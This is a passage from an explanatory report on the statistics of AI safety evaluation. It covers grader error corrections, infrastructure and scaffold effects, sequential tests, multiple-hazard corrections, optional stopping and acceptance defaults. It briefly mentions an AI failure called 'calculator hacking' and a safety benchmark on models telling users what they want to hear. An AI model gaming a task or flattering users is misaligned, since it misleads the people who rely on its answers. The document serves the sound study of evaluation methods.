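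A developer could use such a record to set a margin. If past predictions were usually within a factor of five, and the limit is one failure in 1,000, the upper bound before release should be no more than one in 5,000. This margin would not have covered calculator hacking, so the developer would still need to monitor the system in use. In March 2026, NIST described the need for such monitoring as growing. Monitoring also has to continue, because failure rates often varied more while a single model was in service than between successive models.

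Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is accurate enough for a rough estimate, but not for judging a system whose rate is near the threshold. Sampling real use also does not solve the problem of rare harms. If a new model has tools or abilities that its predecessor lacked, people will make requests that appear in no earlier conversation.

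## Grader mistakes and test conditions

Williams and colleagues used the same automated grader before and after release, so many of its mistakes would have affected both the predicted and actual failure rates. When a team compares a failure rate with a fixed threshold, the grader's mistakes affect only the failure rate. The team usually calculates its interval as if every label were correct and the software and hardware that ran the test had no effect on the result.

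### When false alarms outnumber failures

Like the eye-screening devices, a grader has a sensitivity, the share of unsafe replies it flags, and a specificity, the share of safe replies it passes. One minus the specificity is the false-alarm rate. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, and the system fails on 2% of prompts. Out of 10,000 replies, 200 are unsafe, and the grader flags 180 of them. It also flags 294 of the 9,800 safe replies. With 474 flags in total, the team reports a failure rate of 4.74%, more than twice the true rate, even though the grader grades about 97% of the replies correctly.

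| Prompts | Replies flagged | 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 1,000 | 47 | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 474 | 4.3% to 5.2% |

Using more prompts reduces sampling error, but the grader's false alarm rate stays the same, so the interval narrows around a failure rate of 4.74% instead of the true 2%. With 10,000 prompts, the one-sided upper bound is about 5.1%, so a system that is 98% safe fails a 95% safety threshold. With a 97% threshold, the test would almost always reject even a system that never failed.

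Missed failures are more dangerous than false alarms. If a grader raises no false alarms but catches only half of the unsafe replies, a system that fails 7% of the time gets about 35 flags in 1,000 replies, few enough to pass a threshold of 95% safe replies.

Graders that rely on fixed tests also make mistakes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are broken, a problem that running the tasks more often would not fix.

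### Correcting the count

If a team knows the grader's error rates, it can work back to the true failure rate p. Let Se be the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate. The flagged share q is made up of real failures that the grader catches and safe replies that it wrongly flags:

q = Se × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states in this failure-rate form:

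p = (q − f) / (Se − f)

In the example, the formula gives (4.74% − 3%) / 0.87, or 2%. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. When J is small, the formula magnifies any error in the other numbers.

In practice, the team has to estimate Se and f by having people label some replies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes the uncertainty from this step. Leaving out its small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

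SE = √( q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ) / (Se − f)

where n is the number of replies that only the grader labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe replies that people labelled. In simulations with 1,000 graded replies and 200 human labels, the uncorrected interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the grader's two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

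That coverage requires a wider interval. With 10,000 graded replies, 200 known safe replies and 20 known unsafe ones, the example gives a failure rate of 2% ± 2.7 points. Unlimited grading would barely change the margin, because nearly all of it comes from estimating the false-alarm rate on only 200 replies. Having people label 220 randomly chosen replies and ignoring the grader would have given a margin of about 1.9 points. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven graders they tried was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

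*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into an acceptance rule. The rule converts the limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the flagged share, so a 5% limit becomes 3% + 0.87 × 5%, or 7.35%. It then lowers this limit to allow for sampling error and uncertainty about the grader, to about 5.3% in the example. The system with 4.74% of its replies flagged therefore passes. If the team knew the grader's error rates exactly, the limit would be about 6.9%, so uncertainty about the grader lowers the limit far more than sampling error in the 10,000 graded replies does.

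The paper also derives when this rule is more likely to pass a good system than a test that uses only the human labels. For a 2% failure rate, a 5% limit and a sensitivity of 90%, the rule has this advantage only if the false-alarm rate is below about 0.5%. The rule is meant to cap false acceptance at a chosen level, but the cap in the paper's theorem includes error terms that shrink only as the labels accumulate, so the guarantee is weak when there are only a handful of known unsafe replies.

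### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the grader's overall bias without estimating its two error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it to give valid intervals whatever model supplies the predictions. In a safety test, it works like this:

1. The grader labels a large set of replies, for example 10,000, and flags 4.74% of them.
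2. People label a random sample of 300 further replies, and the grader labels the same 300.
3. The team compares the two sets of labels. If people find 6 unsafe replies and the grader flags 14, the grader's rate is too high by 8 in 300, or 2.7 points.
4. The team subtracts this from 4.74% to get a failure rate of 2.1%, with an interval that reflects the sampling error in both sets.

A poor grader can make this estimate noisier than the human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore add a weight, λ, that the software chooses from the data:

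failure rate = human rate on the 300 + λ × (grader's rate on the 10,000 − grader's rate on the 300)

When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and when λ is 1, it is ordinary PPI. The best λ in the example is about 0.37. The table gives the margins to expect from each method, which are rough because they rely on large-sample formulas and only about six failures among the human labels.

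| Method | Failure rate and 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Grader's labels taken as correct | 4.7% ± 0.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2% ± 2.3 points |
| Ordinary PPI | 2% ± 2.0 points |
| 300 human labels alone | 2% ± 1.6 points |
| PPI++ | 2% ± 1.3 points |

The narrowest interval is the only one that misses the true rate. By adding 10,000 automatic labels, PPI++ gives the 300 human labels about the precision of 440, which is a modest gain. The gain depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones, which is 0.33 here. Arawjo recommends aiming for at least 0.4 and thinks a grader below about 0.2 is not worth using.

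Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, with human labels for a tenth of each dataset. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for ordinary PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. In some cases, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true rate. Lee and colleagues report much narrower Rogan-Gladen intervals for other Chatbot Arena data, at 18 to 27 points with 95% confidence. Chen and colleagues' intervals were probably wider because they had fewer than 50 human labels and, in half their comparisons, a grader with a Youden's J of only 0.14. By the ordinary formula, those human labels alone would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points, so using graders that weak did not narrow the intervals.

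Unlike PPI, Rogan-Gladen doesn't require the human-labelled replies to contain the same share of failures as the test, so a team can collect extra unsafe replies to measure sensitivity. If half of the human-labelled replies were unsafe, PPI would wrongly raise the failure rate in the example from 4.7% to about 8.2%.

Rogan-Gladen assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes on every model. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 3% on an old model and 1% on its successor, and both models fail 2% of the time. If the team reuses the old model's calibration, the successor's corrected failure rate is below zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind on biology questions, where one grader had a Youden's J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. In a case study, sharing the calibration between two models led to a confident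 conclusion that the better one was worse. Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each model before trusting a correction, which gives up much of the saving in human labels.

### High agreement and false findings

Researchers often check a grader against people on a small sample, report high agreement and then analyse the grader's labels as if they were correct. Arawjo simulated this practice to measure how often it finds a difference between two groups when none exists. A sound test at the usual significance level does so 5% of the time. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers call "almost perfect", and returned to that rate only when agreement was above 0.99. A plausible explanation is that a consistent grader adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one group looks statistically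 significant.

For pass-or-fail labels, higher agreement reduced the risk of finding a difference that did not exist, but not enough. When Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81, about 37% of tests still found such a difference. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) kept that rate near 5%.

Arawjo also shows this with real data. Six language models graded 860 student essays on four topics, and their average scores had a kappa of 0.66 with human ratings. An ordinary test on the models' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06. With PPI and 30 human labels per topic, the difference disappeared. Across 300 random selections of essays for people to label, the corrected analysis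 produced a false finding 3.7% of the time, the same rate as human labels alone. Arawjo chose topics with nearly equal true scores, so the result shows that the error can happen but doesn't measure how common it is.

The evalstats package requires at least 15 human labels to apply PPI, and Arawjo advises collecting 30 per condition. Both numbers are too low for a system that rarely fails. In the example, 15 random labels have a 62% chance of showing no disagreement with the grader, and 30 have a 38% chance. If the labels show no disagreement, ordinary PPI would leave the 4.74% rate unchanged and add nothing to the margin. Arawjo acknowledges that PPI assumes the grader is perfect in this case, and suggests adding two imaginary disagreements, one in each direction. This would widen the interval but leave it centred on the wrong rate.

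All these corrections also treat the human labels as correct. If reviewers disagree about what counts as unsafe, the corrected rate depends on the rule the team used to settle disagreements.

### Infrastructure, scaffolds and providers

Human labels can reveal a grader's mistakes, but not how the system would have behaved on different hardware or with different software. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports results for one model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding test for AI agents, at six levels of computing resources. The success rate was 6 points higher with unlimited resources than under strict limits. Up to three times the recommended resources, the extra memory mainly prevented crashes, and changes in the score were within the noise. Beyond that, the extra resources made the test easier because agents could solve tasks that had been out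 of reach, for example by installing large software packages.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined two other test conditions. The first is the scaffold, the software that gives an agent its instructions and tools. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems, by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The second is the company that hosts the model. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, scores for the open model GLM-4.6 on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond ranged from around 80% to below 40%, depending on the host.

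The table compares these shifts with the 95% sampling margin for a single score of about the same size.

| What changed | Shift in score | Sampling margin |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature, GPQA-Diamond (198 questions) | 6 points | ±5.9 points |
| Hosting company, GPQA-Diamond (198 questions) | about 40 points | ±5.6 points |
| Scaffold, SWE-bench Verified (500 problems) | up to 11 or 15 points | ±4.2 points |
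| Memory, part of SWE-bench (227 problems, 10 runs each) | 1.5 points | about ±2 points, if all runs are independent |
| Computing resources, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 points | intervals spanning 1 to 2 points, according to Anthropic |

Sampling error could explain the effects of prompt and temperature, but not those of scaffold or host. Scores also vary between runs under identical conditions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. A single run at each memory setting would therefore probably have missed the 1.5-point effect.

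The 40-point gap between hosts overstates the usual problem, because Epoch AI counted technical errors as wrong answers, which it normally avoids in published results. In a safety test, the same errors would raise the score if empty replies were counted as safe, since they contain nothing harmful. If a fault blanked half the replies at random, a 2% failure rate would then appear as 1%. Teams should exclude such replies from the count and report how many there were.

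These benchmarks measure capability, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found similar effects in 60,112 safety evaluations of six models. Two common scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than 2 points. A third, which splits a question between several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). This scaffold often left out the answer options when it split the question, so the copies were no longer answering a multiple-choice question. The averages also hid large differences between models. On a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, the same scaffold lowered one model's score by 16.8 points and raised another's by 18.8.

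In a separate experiment, removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions shifted most safety and knowledge scores by about 5 to 20 points. Gringras attributes this gap to the whole measurement procedure because the scoring method changed along with the question format. A language model graded the open-ended answers, while a simple program scored the multiple-choice ones. The effects of grader error and test conditions can therefore be hard to separate.

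### Modelled error, a range or a margin

A team can include errors from grader mistakes and test conditions in the interval. This is the best option for grader mistakes, because a random sample of human labels measures them directly. For test conditions, the team could treat the set-up as another source of random variation. Suppose scores vary between set-ups with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. For a 98% safe system tested on 400 prompts, the margin would grow from ±1.4 points to ±3.2. With 10,000 prompts it would still be about ±3.0, which reflects the real uncertainty much better than the ±0.3 points from sampling alone.

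The 1.5 is hard to estimate because few teams try more than three or four set-ups. With three, the usual multiplier of 1.96 rises to 4.3. Set-ups are also not random draws from a population. Gringras's results suggest that a figure measured on one model may not apply to another, and a customer who will use only one scaffold has little interest in the average over all of them.

Reporting a range over several set-ups avoids these assumptions. Gringras recalculates the main results under 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and ways of handling unreadable answers, and under 384 in a wider exploratory analysis. Readers can then see whether a conclusion depends on one choice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) similarly recommends running each task five times and deliberately varying prompts, data formats and infrastructure. It notes that, according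 to NIST's own draft, the statistical analysis may not account for such conditions.

However, a range has no confidence level, and its width depends on the set-ups chosen, so a developer could keep it narrow by trying only similar ones. Requiring the system to pass under every set-up also takes many more prompts. With a 95% threshold, a 98% safe system passes a 400-prompt test 94% of the time. If the team splits the 400 prompts between four set-ups and requires a pass in each, the chance falls to under 3%. A small budget is better spent on testing the exact configuration users will get, with a full-sized sample.

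The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold and leave the interval unchanged. Anthropic suggests treating leaderboard gaps below 3 points with scepticism unless the developers have documented and matched their set-ups. A safety team could add the same margin and require a lower bound of 98% when it needs 95%. This rule is easy to state before testing and doesn't require a statistical model. But a system that is 99% safe would then need more than 900 prompts for an 80% chance of passing, compared with about 124 without the margin. The 3-point figure also comes from coding tests on which models often fail, and adding it to a 99% threshold would require an impossible safety rate of 102%.

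For rare failures, a margin should therefore be a factor that multiplies the failure rate. A developer could base this factor on its record of past predictions, but without such a record, the size of the factor is a judgement. A margin is most useful for faults that nobody has measured. The team should report it separately from the interval, so that readers can tell how much of the caution comes from data. If the interval already includes grader error or differences between set-ups, adding a margin for the same errors would count them twice and lead the team to reject more safe systems.

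## Repeated tests and many hazards

A 95% lower bound limits false acceptance to 5% for one test of one system against one threshold. But a team may repeat a test, check the results before it ends, or test for many hazards and report only the best results. These practices can raise the false acceptance rate far above 5%, even if the team computes every interval correctly.

### Another attempt, or another look

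Suppose a system's failure rate is exactly at the limit, and the developer can repeat the test on fresh prompts until the system passes. If each attempt has a 5% chance of false acceptance, five independent attempts have a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6% chance of at least one false acceptance. A team that wants to allow five attempts can limit the chance of false acceptance to 1% per attempt. With a 95% threshold, passing with no failures then takes 90 prompts per attempt rather than 59.

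Checking a single test repeatedly has a similar effect. Suppose a team plans 234 prompts and will accept up to six failures, which keeps false acceptance under 5%. But it computes the bound after every prompt and stops as soon as the system passes. The system can then pass with no failures in 59 prompts, one failure in 93, two in 124, and so on. A borderline system passes by prompt 59 in 4.8% of tests, by prompt 124 in 9.3%, and by prompt 234 in 13.5%. If testing could continue indefinitely, a borderline system would be certain to pass eventually. Systems well below the threshold benefit much less. One that is 92% safe passes by prompt 234 only about 1% of the time.

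*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval has its stated coverage only if the number of queries is fixed beforehand. A team that wants to be able to stop testing early needs a method designed for that.

### Wald's sequential test

The oldest such method is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for quality control. It compares two failure rates, one that the team wants to accept and one that it wants to reject. With rates of 2% and 5%, it works like this:

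1. Choose the permitted errors, for example a 5% chance of accepting the 5% system and a 20% chance of rejecting the 2% system.
2. Start the likelihood ratio Λ at 1. After each safe reply, multiply it by 0.95/0.98, or 0.969. After each unsafe reply, multiply it by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5.
3. Accept the system if Λ falls to 0.05/0.80 = 0.0625, and reject it if Λ rises to 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. Otherwise, run another prompt.

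*Sequential Acceptance Testing*, a set of university course notes, gives the boundary formulas. In the following run, the only unsafe reply is to prompt 40.

| Prompts so far | Unsafe replies | Λ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0 | 0.30 | Continue |
| 40 | 1 | 0.74 | Continue |
| 100 | 1 | 0.12 | Continue |
| 120 | 1 | 0.062 | Accept |

Without the unsafe reply, the system would have passed at prompt 90. With two unsafe replies in the first ten prompts, it would have failed. The team doesn't have to calculate Λ during the test, because the boundaries are two parallel lines on a chart of failures against prompts, as the trade site Accendo Reliability shows. Here the system passes if the number of failures after n prompts is at most 0.0328n − 2.93, and fails if it is at least 0.0328n + 1.64.

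By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 157 prompts on average for the 2% system and 82 for the 5% system, compared with 234 for the fixed test. The true averages are somewhat higher because the unsafe reply that triggers rejection usually carries Λ well past the boundary. *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials*, a US Census Bureau report, notes that the test meets the chosen error rates only approximately. The false acceptance rate in this example could be as high as 6.25%. Lowering the acceptance boundary to 0.05 guarantees the 5% limit, and a system with no unsafe replies then passes after 97 prompts. A run can also last longer than the fixed test, so the team may want to set a maximum number of prompts and withhold acceptance if the test reaches it.

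*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) applies the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) to claims that a model cannot do something dangerous. It treats such a claim as a one-sided test of whether the model's success rate is below a safety threshold. When the capability is absent, the SPRT needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test with the same guarantees. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also find that several widely cited evaluations used too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

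Any valid test, sequential or not, needs at least 59 trials to show at 95% confidence that a success rate is below 5%. A sequential test can therefore save trials only compared with a fixed test of more than 59 trials, such as one that allows a few successes.

### Intervals that hold at every look

The SPRT produces a decision to accept or reject, but a team may also want an interval that it can check at any time. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The team can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and the last interval still has at least 95% coverage.

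The simplest construction divides the permitted error among the looks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how models work, gives look n the share

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

where δ is the total permitted error. These shares shrink fast enough to add up to δ over infinitely many looks. The paper then uses Hoeffding's inequality to set the margin at √( ln(2/δₙ) / 2n ). This is valid, but it ignores the fact that scores near 100% vary little, so it is very wasteful for safe systems.

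A better method uses a prior and rules out a failure rate once the posterior density at that rate has fallen to a twentieth of the prior density. The table shows how many prompts a system must handle without a failure to meet a 95% threshold under each method.

| Method | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|
| One look, at a size fixed in advance | 59 |
| Five looks planned in advance, with 1% error each | 90 |
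| A look after every prompt, using a flat prior | 158 |
| A look after every prompt, using exact binomial bounds at level δₙ | 290 |
| A look after every prompt, using the Hoeffding margin | 4,172 |

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, show that a well-chosen confidence sequence can stay less than twice as wide as the ordinary large-sample interval while the number of trials grows 100,000-fold. Matching the ordinary interval's width can take up to about four times as many trials. If a team only needs to check its results a few times, planning those checks in advance takes far fewer trials than using a method that allows a check after every prompt.

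### Twenty hazards

When a team tests a system for 20 hazards, the effect on the chance of false acceptance depends on what the team claims. If the system must pass every test to be accepted, the team doesn't need to correct for multiple tests. A system that is inadequate on one hazard has at most a 5% chance of passing that hazard's test, and requiring it to pass the other 19 can only lower its chance of being accepted.

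This rule can reject a system whose true safety rate exceeds the threshold on every hazard. A system that is 98% safe on every hazard has about a 94% chance of passing a 400-prompt test against a 95% threshold. If the 20 tests are independent, it has less than a 30% chance of passing all of them. Raising that chance to 90% takes roughly 650 prompts per hazard, or 13,000 in total.

False acceptance becomes more likely if the developer looks at the results and then advertises the hazards on which the system passed. If the system is exactly at the limit on all 20 hazards, the chance that it passes at least one test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each test is allowed 0.25%. Passing with no failures then takes 117 prompts per hazard instead of 59. The correction also works when results on different hazards are related, although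 it is then stricter than necessary.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive Bonferroni corrections for testing several capabilities at once, and a less strict alternative called Simes. A developer needs one of these corrections if it reports whichever areas came out well, but not if it claims only "no dangerous capability in any of the 20 areas" and withdraws the claim if one test fails.

### Choosing a cut-off from many

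Many systems act on an answer only if a confidence score is high enough, and their developers choose the cut-off by trying many candidates on labelled cases. The candidate that looks best is usually there partly by luck, so an ordinary interval for its error rate is too optimistic. The same problem arises when a developer tries ten system prompts and keeps the best. If the system's failure rate is exactly at the limit with all ten, and each gets its own 59-prompt test, there is a 40% chance that at least one test shows no failures.

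*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) accepts GPT-5 mini's answers to factual questions only when the model's stated confidence reaches a cut-off. The researchers fixed 101 candidate cut-offs in advance and computed a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the error rate for each, allowing each bound at most a 0.05/101 chance of being too low. All 101 bounds therefore hold together with at least 95% confidence, so the researchers could choose the loosest cut-off whose bound met their target without weakening that guarantee. With about 2,850 labelled questions and a target of at most 30% wrong answers, the chosen cut-offs accepted about 43% of new answers, of which about a quarter were wrong. No cut-off met a target of 10%.

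The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary here because neighbouring cut-offs accept mostly the same answers. Ordered testing avoids some of this excess strictness. The team starts with a strict cut-off, moves to the next looser one only if the last one passed, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad cut-off only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The team can therefore test each cut-off at the full 5% level if it fixed the order in advance.

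The strictest cut-offs often accept too few answers to pass, so Zong and colleagues used ten starting points with a permitted error of 0.5% each. At a 20% target, this raised the share of answers accepted from 19.7% to 23.2% with one prompting method. With another, no cut-off was certified, although one that accepted 16% of answers had been certified using Bonferroni.

In two studies, cut-offs chosen without a correction often exceeded the risk limit on new data. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested models that make quick yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to block a prompt. Cut-offs chosen on observed error alone exceeded the limit in 51.7% of cases, compared with 7.8% for cut-offs certified by ordered testing. A rate near half is expected when a developer picks the cut-off that only just meets the limit, and the average excess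 was small, at 1.2 percentage points. Certification found no usable cut-off in 129 of 282 settings. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) used questions about medical images and found that uncorrected cut-offs broke a 20% error limit in 14 of 36 cases and certified ones in 1 of 20.

Another solution is to choose the cut-off on one part of the data and certify it on the rest. The second part then tests only one candidate, so no correction for multiple tests is needed. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), this produced a certificate in 12 of 20 random splits, while Bonferroni produced none. The guarantee fails if results from the second part influence the choice. Bonferroni similarly requires that the list of candidates not depend on the data that certify them, as *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) states explicitly.

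Strict limits are hard to meet with any of these methods. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) tested 23 rules with a Bonferroni correction and repeated the procedure 20 times. The procedure certified a rule in half of the repeats at an error limit of 1.5%, in a quarter at 1% and in none at 0.5%.

### Does the stopping rule matter?

Many Bayesians consider corrections for early stopping unnecessary because updating a prior uses only the probability of the observed results at each possible failure rate. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) argues that a stopping rule can make certain results more common, but equally so under both hypotheses, so the ratio of the results' probabilities under the two hypotheses stays the same. Two teams with the same prior and the same 2 failures in 100 prompts therefore get the same posterior, even if one planned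 100 prompts and the other stopped because it liked the result. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) calls this general idea the stopping rule principle.

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, relies on this principle in optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once a 97% credible interval is narrow enough, for example 5 percentage points wide. In nine trials, each with about 2,000 planned model runs, the tool cut the number of runs by 57% to 97% and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average. Stopping when an estimate is precise is less open to abuse than stopping when a system passes. But Pilditch acknowledges that the tool doesn't guarantee the interval's coverage, only its width. In one simulation, intervals with a nominal level of 94% contained the true value about 80% of the time. The tool is more cautious only when scores are below 1%, so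 a safety team should score unsafe replies as 1 and safe ones as 0. With the opposite scoring, the tool would apply no extra caution to a system that rarely fails.

To see whether the Bayesian argument protects against false acceptance, suppose a team starts from a flat prior and accepts a system as soon as the probability that it is at least 95% safe reaches 95%. The system can pass with no failures in 58 prompts, one failure in 92 prompts or two in 123. A system that is exactly 95% safe passes by prompt 58 in 5.1% of tests and by prompt 233 in 13.9%. This increase is almost the same as for the team that kept checking its confidence bound.

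The posterior is still correct if the prior matches the systems being tested. If the team tested many systems whose failure rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, at most 5% of those it accepted would miss the threshold, no matter when it stopped testing. But real systems don't follow that distribution. If a developer's systems are all 94.9% safe, every acceptance is false, and stopping early leads to more false acceptances.

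de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, found the same divide in simulations that stopped once the odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. When they drew the true values from the prior, the stated odds were accurate. When they fixed a plausible true value instead, the stated odds were too high on average in the tests that stopped early. They conclude that only people who would bet according to their prior can fully ignore the stopping rule. The Jeffreys prior has a further problem, because the formula that defines it gives a different prior if the number of trials depends on the results.

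A team can also use a prior without believing it. *Safe Testing* (2019) describes such a prior as closer to hope than to belief. A badly chosen prior makes the test take longer, but the limit on false acceptance still holds. The flat-prior method that needs 158 clean prompts works this way. For a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit, the ratio of prior to posterior density behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, which has at most a one in 20 chance of ever growing twentyfold. This guarantee holds for every true failure rate, which is why the method needs 100 more prompts than the 58 required for a 95% posterior probability.

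### Registering the plan

Both sides benefit if the team publishes its plan before testing. The plan fixes the number of attempts, looks at the data, hazards and candidate cut-offs, which those who rely on confidence levels need to calculate the probability of false acceptance. It also fixes the prior that Bayesians will use.

The plan also helps reveal missing data, which would mislead a Bayesian too, even though the stopping rule may not affect the posterior. Suppose a developer runs five tests of 59 prompts and publishes only the one without failures. With a flat prior, a reader would conclude that there is a 95% probability that the system's safety rate is at least 95%. If the other four tests had 12 failures between them, the probability based on all 295 prompts would be about 72%.

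Registration does not settle which prior to use or whether a guarantee must hold at every true rate. It also works only if the register records abandoned tests, since a developer could otherwise register five plans and publish only the one that succeeded.

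## Who bears the burden when the interval straddles the threshold

A registered plan should also state what happens if the result is inconclusive. After 2 failures in 100 prompts, the one-sided 95% bounds on the safety rate are 93.8% and 99.6%. A threshold of 95% falls between these bounds, so the test doesn't establish whether the system is safe enough. Someone still has to decide whether people can use it, and the default they choose determines who bears the loss if the decision is wrong.

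### Four defaults

When the interval straddles the threshold, the team can decide on the point estimate, require proof of safety, require proof of danger, or test further. With 100 prompts and a 95% threshold, a system passes on the point estimate if it has at most five failures. Requiring proof of safety means accepting the system only if the lower bound on its safety rate is at least 95% (lower-bound acceptance), which allows at most one failure. Requiring proof of danger means keeping the system in use unless the upper bound is below 95%, which takes at least ten failures.

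Further testing needs a plan that accounts for checking the results twice. For example, the team could accept the system after 100 prompts only if it has no failures and reject it if it has ten or more. Otherwise, the team would run 300 more prompts and accept the system if it has at most 12 failures in all 400. Under this plan, a system exactly at the threshold has at most a 4.2% chance of being accepted.

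| Default | Chance of accepting a 92% safe system | Chance of rejecting a 98% safe system | Who bears most of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 18% | 1.5% | Users of bad systems |
| Proof of safety | 0.2% | 60% | Developers, and people a good system would have helped |
| Proof of danger | 72% | under 0.1% | Users of bad systems, and anyone else they harm |
| Test further | under 0.1% | 6% | Whoever pays for the tests or waits for them |

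Requiring proof of danger also rewards developers for testing less. In a test of ten prompts, a system must fail three to be shown to be below the threshold, so a system that is only 80% safe would have a 68% chance of staying in use.

Further testing has the lowest error rates in the table, but a 98% safe system would need the extra 300 prompts 87% of the time. The team also needs a default while the extra tests run. If the system is in use during that time, its users bear the risk, and if it isn't, the developer and potential users bear the burden of the delay.

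### The cost of waiting

Suppose a human process is 95% safe and handles 10,000 cases a month. Keeping out an AI system that is 98% safe causes 300 avoidable failures a month, and replacing the humans with a system that is 92% safe also causes 300. But the two mistakes may last for very different lengths of time. If further testing takes half a month, the delay causes 150 avoidable failures. If nobody notices the bad system for six months, it causes 1,800, or 12 times as many.

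With a flat prior, 2 failures in 100 tests justify acceptance only if a false acceptance is less than 7.8 times as bad as a false rejection. If it is 12 times as bad, the team should wait. If better monitoring would reveal a bad system within a month, a false acceptance becomes only twice as bad, and the team should accept the system even though it has no new test results.

This reasoning depends on being able to withdraw the system. A developer can't recall a model once other people have downloaded its weights, so a borderline result justifies more caution for a model with downloadable weights than for one that runs only on the developer's own servers.

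A developer can also restrict part of a system instead of delaying all of it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes an example in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic was worried about biological misuse, so it had an older model, Opus 4.8, answer a broad range of the biology questions put to Fable 5. People with harmless biology questions bear that burden, while everyone else gets the new model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited this filtering and the delay of an earlier model, Mythos, as evidence that the company takes safety seriously. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz, often a critic of the company, agrees that such choices cost the company a great deal.

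### The EU's acceptance criteria

For general-purpose AI, the European Union has adopted a form of the proof-of-safety default. Under the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers that sign may proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, are acceptable. If they can't, they must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again. They must also act if they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

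Measure 4.1 of the Code sets out how developers make this decision:

1. For each main risk, they define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
2. They explain how they will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why this is adequate.
3. They apply the tiers with a safety margin. It has to allow for later gains in capability, for tests that failed to draw out what the model can do, for the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, and for safeguards that people might get round.

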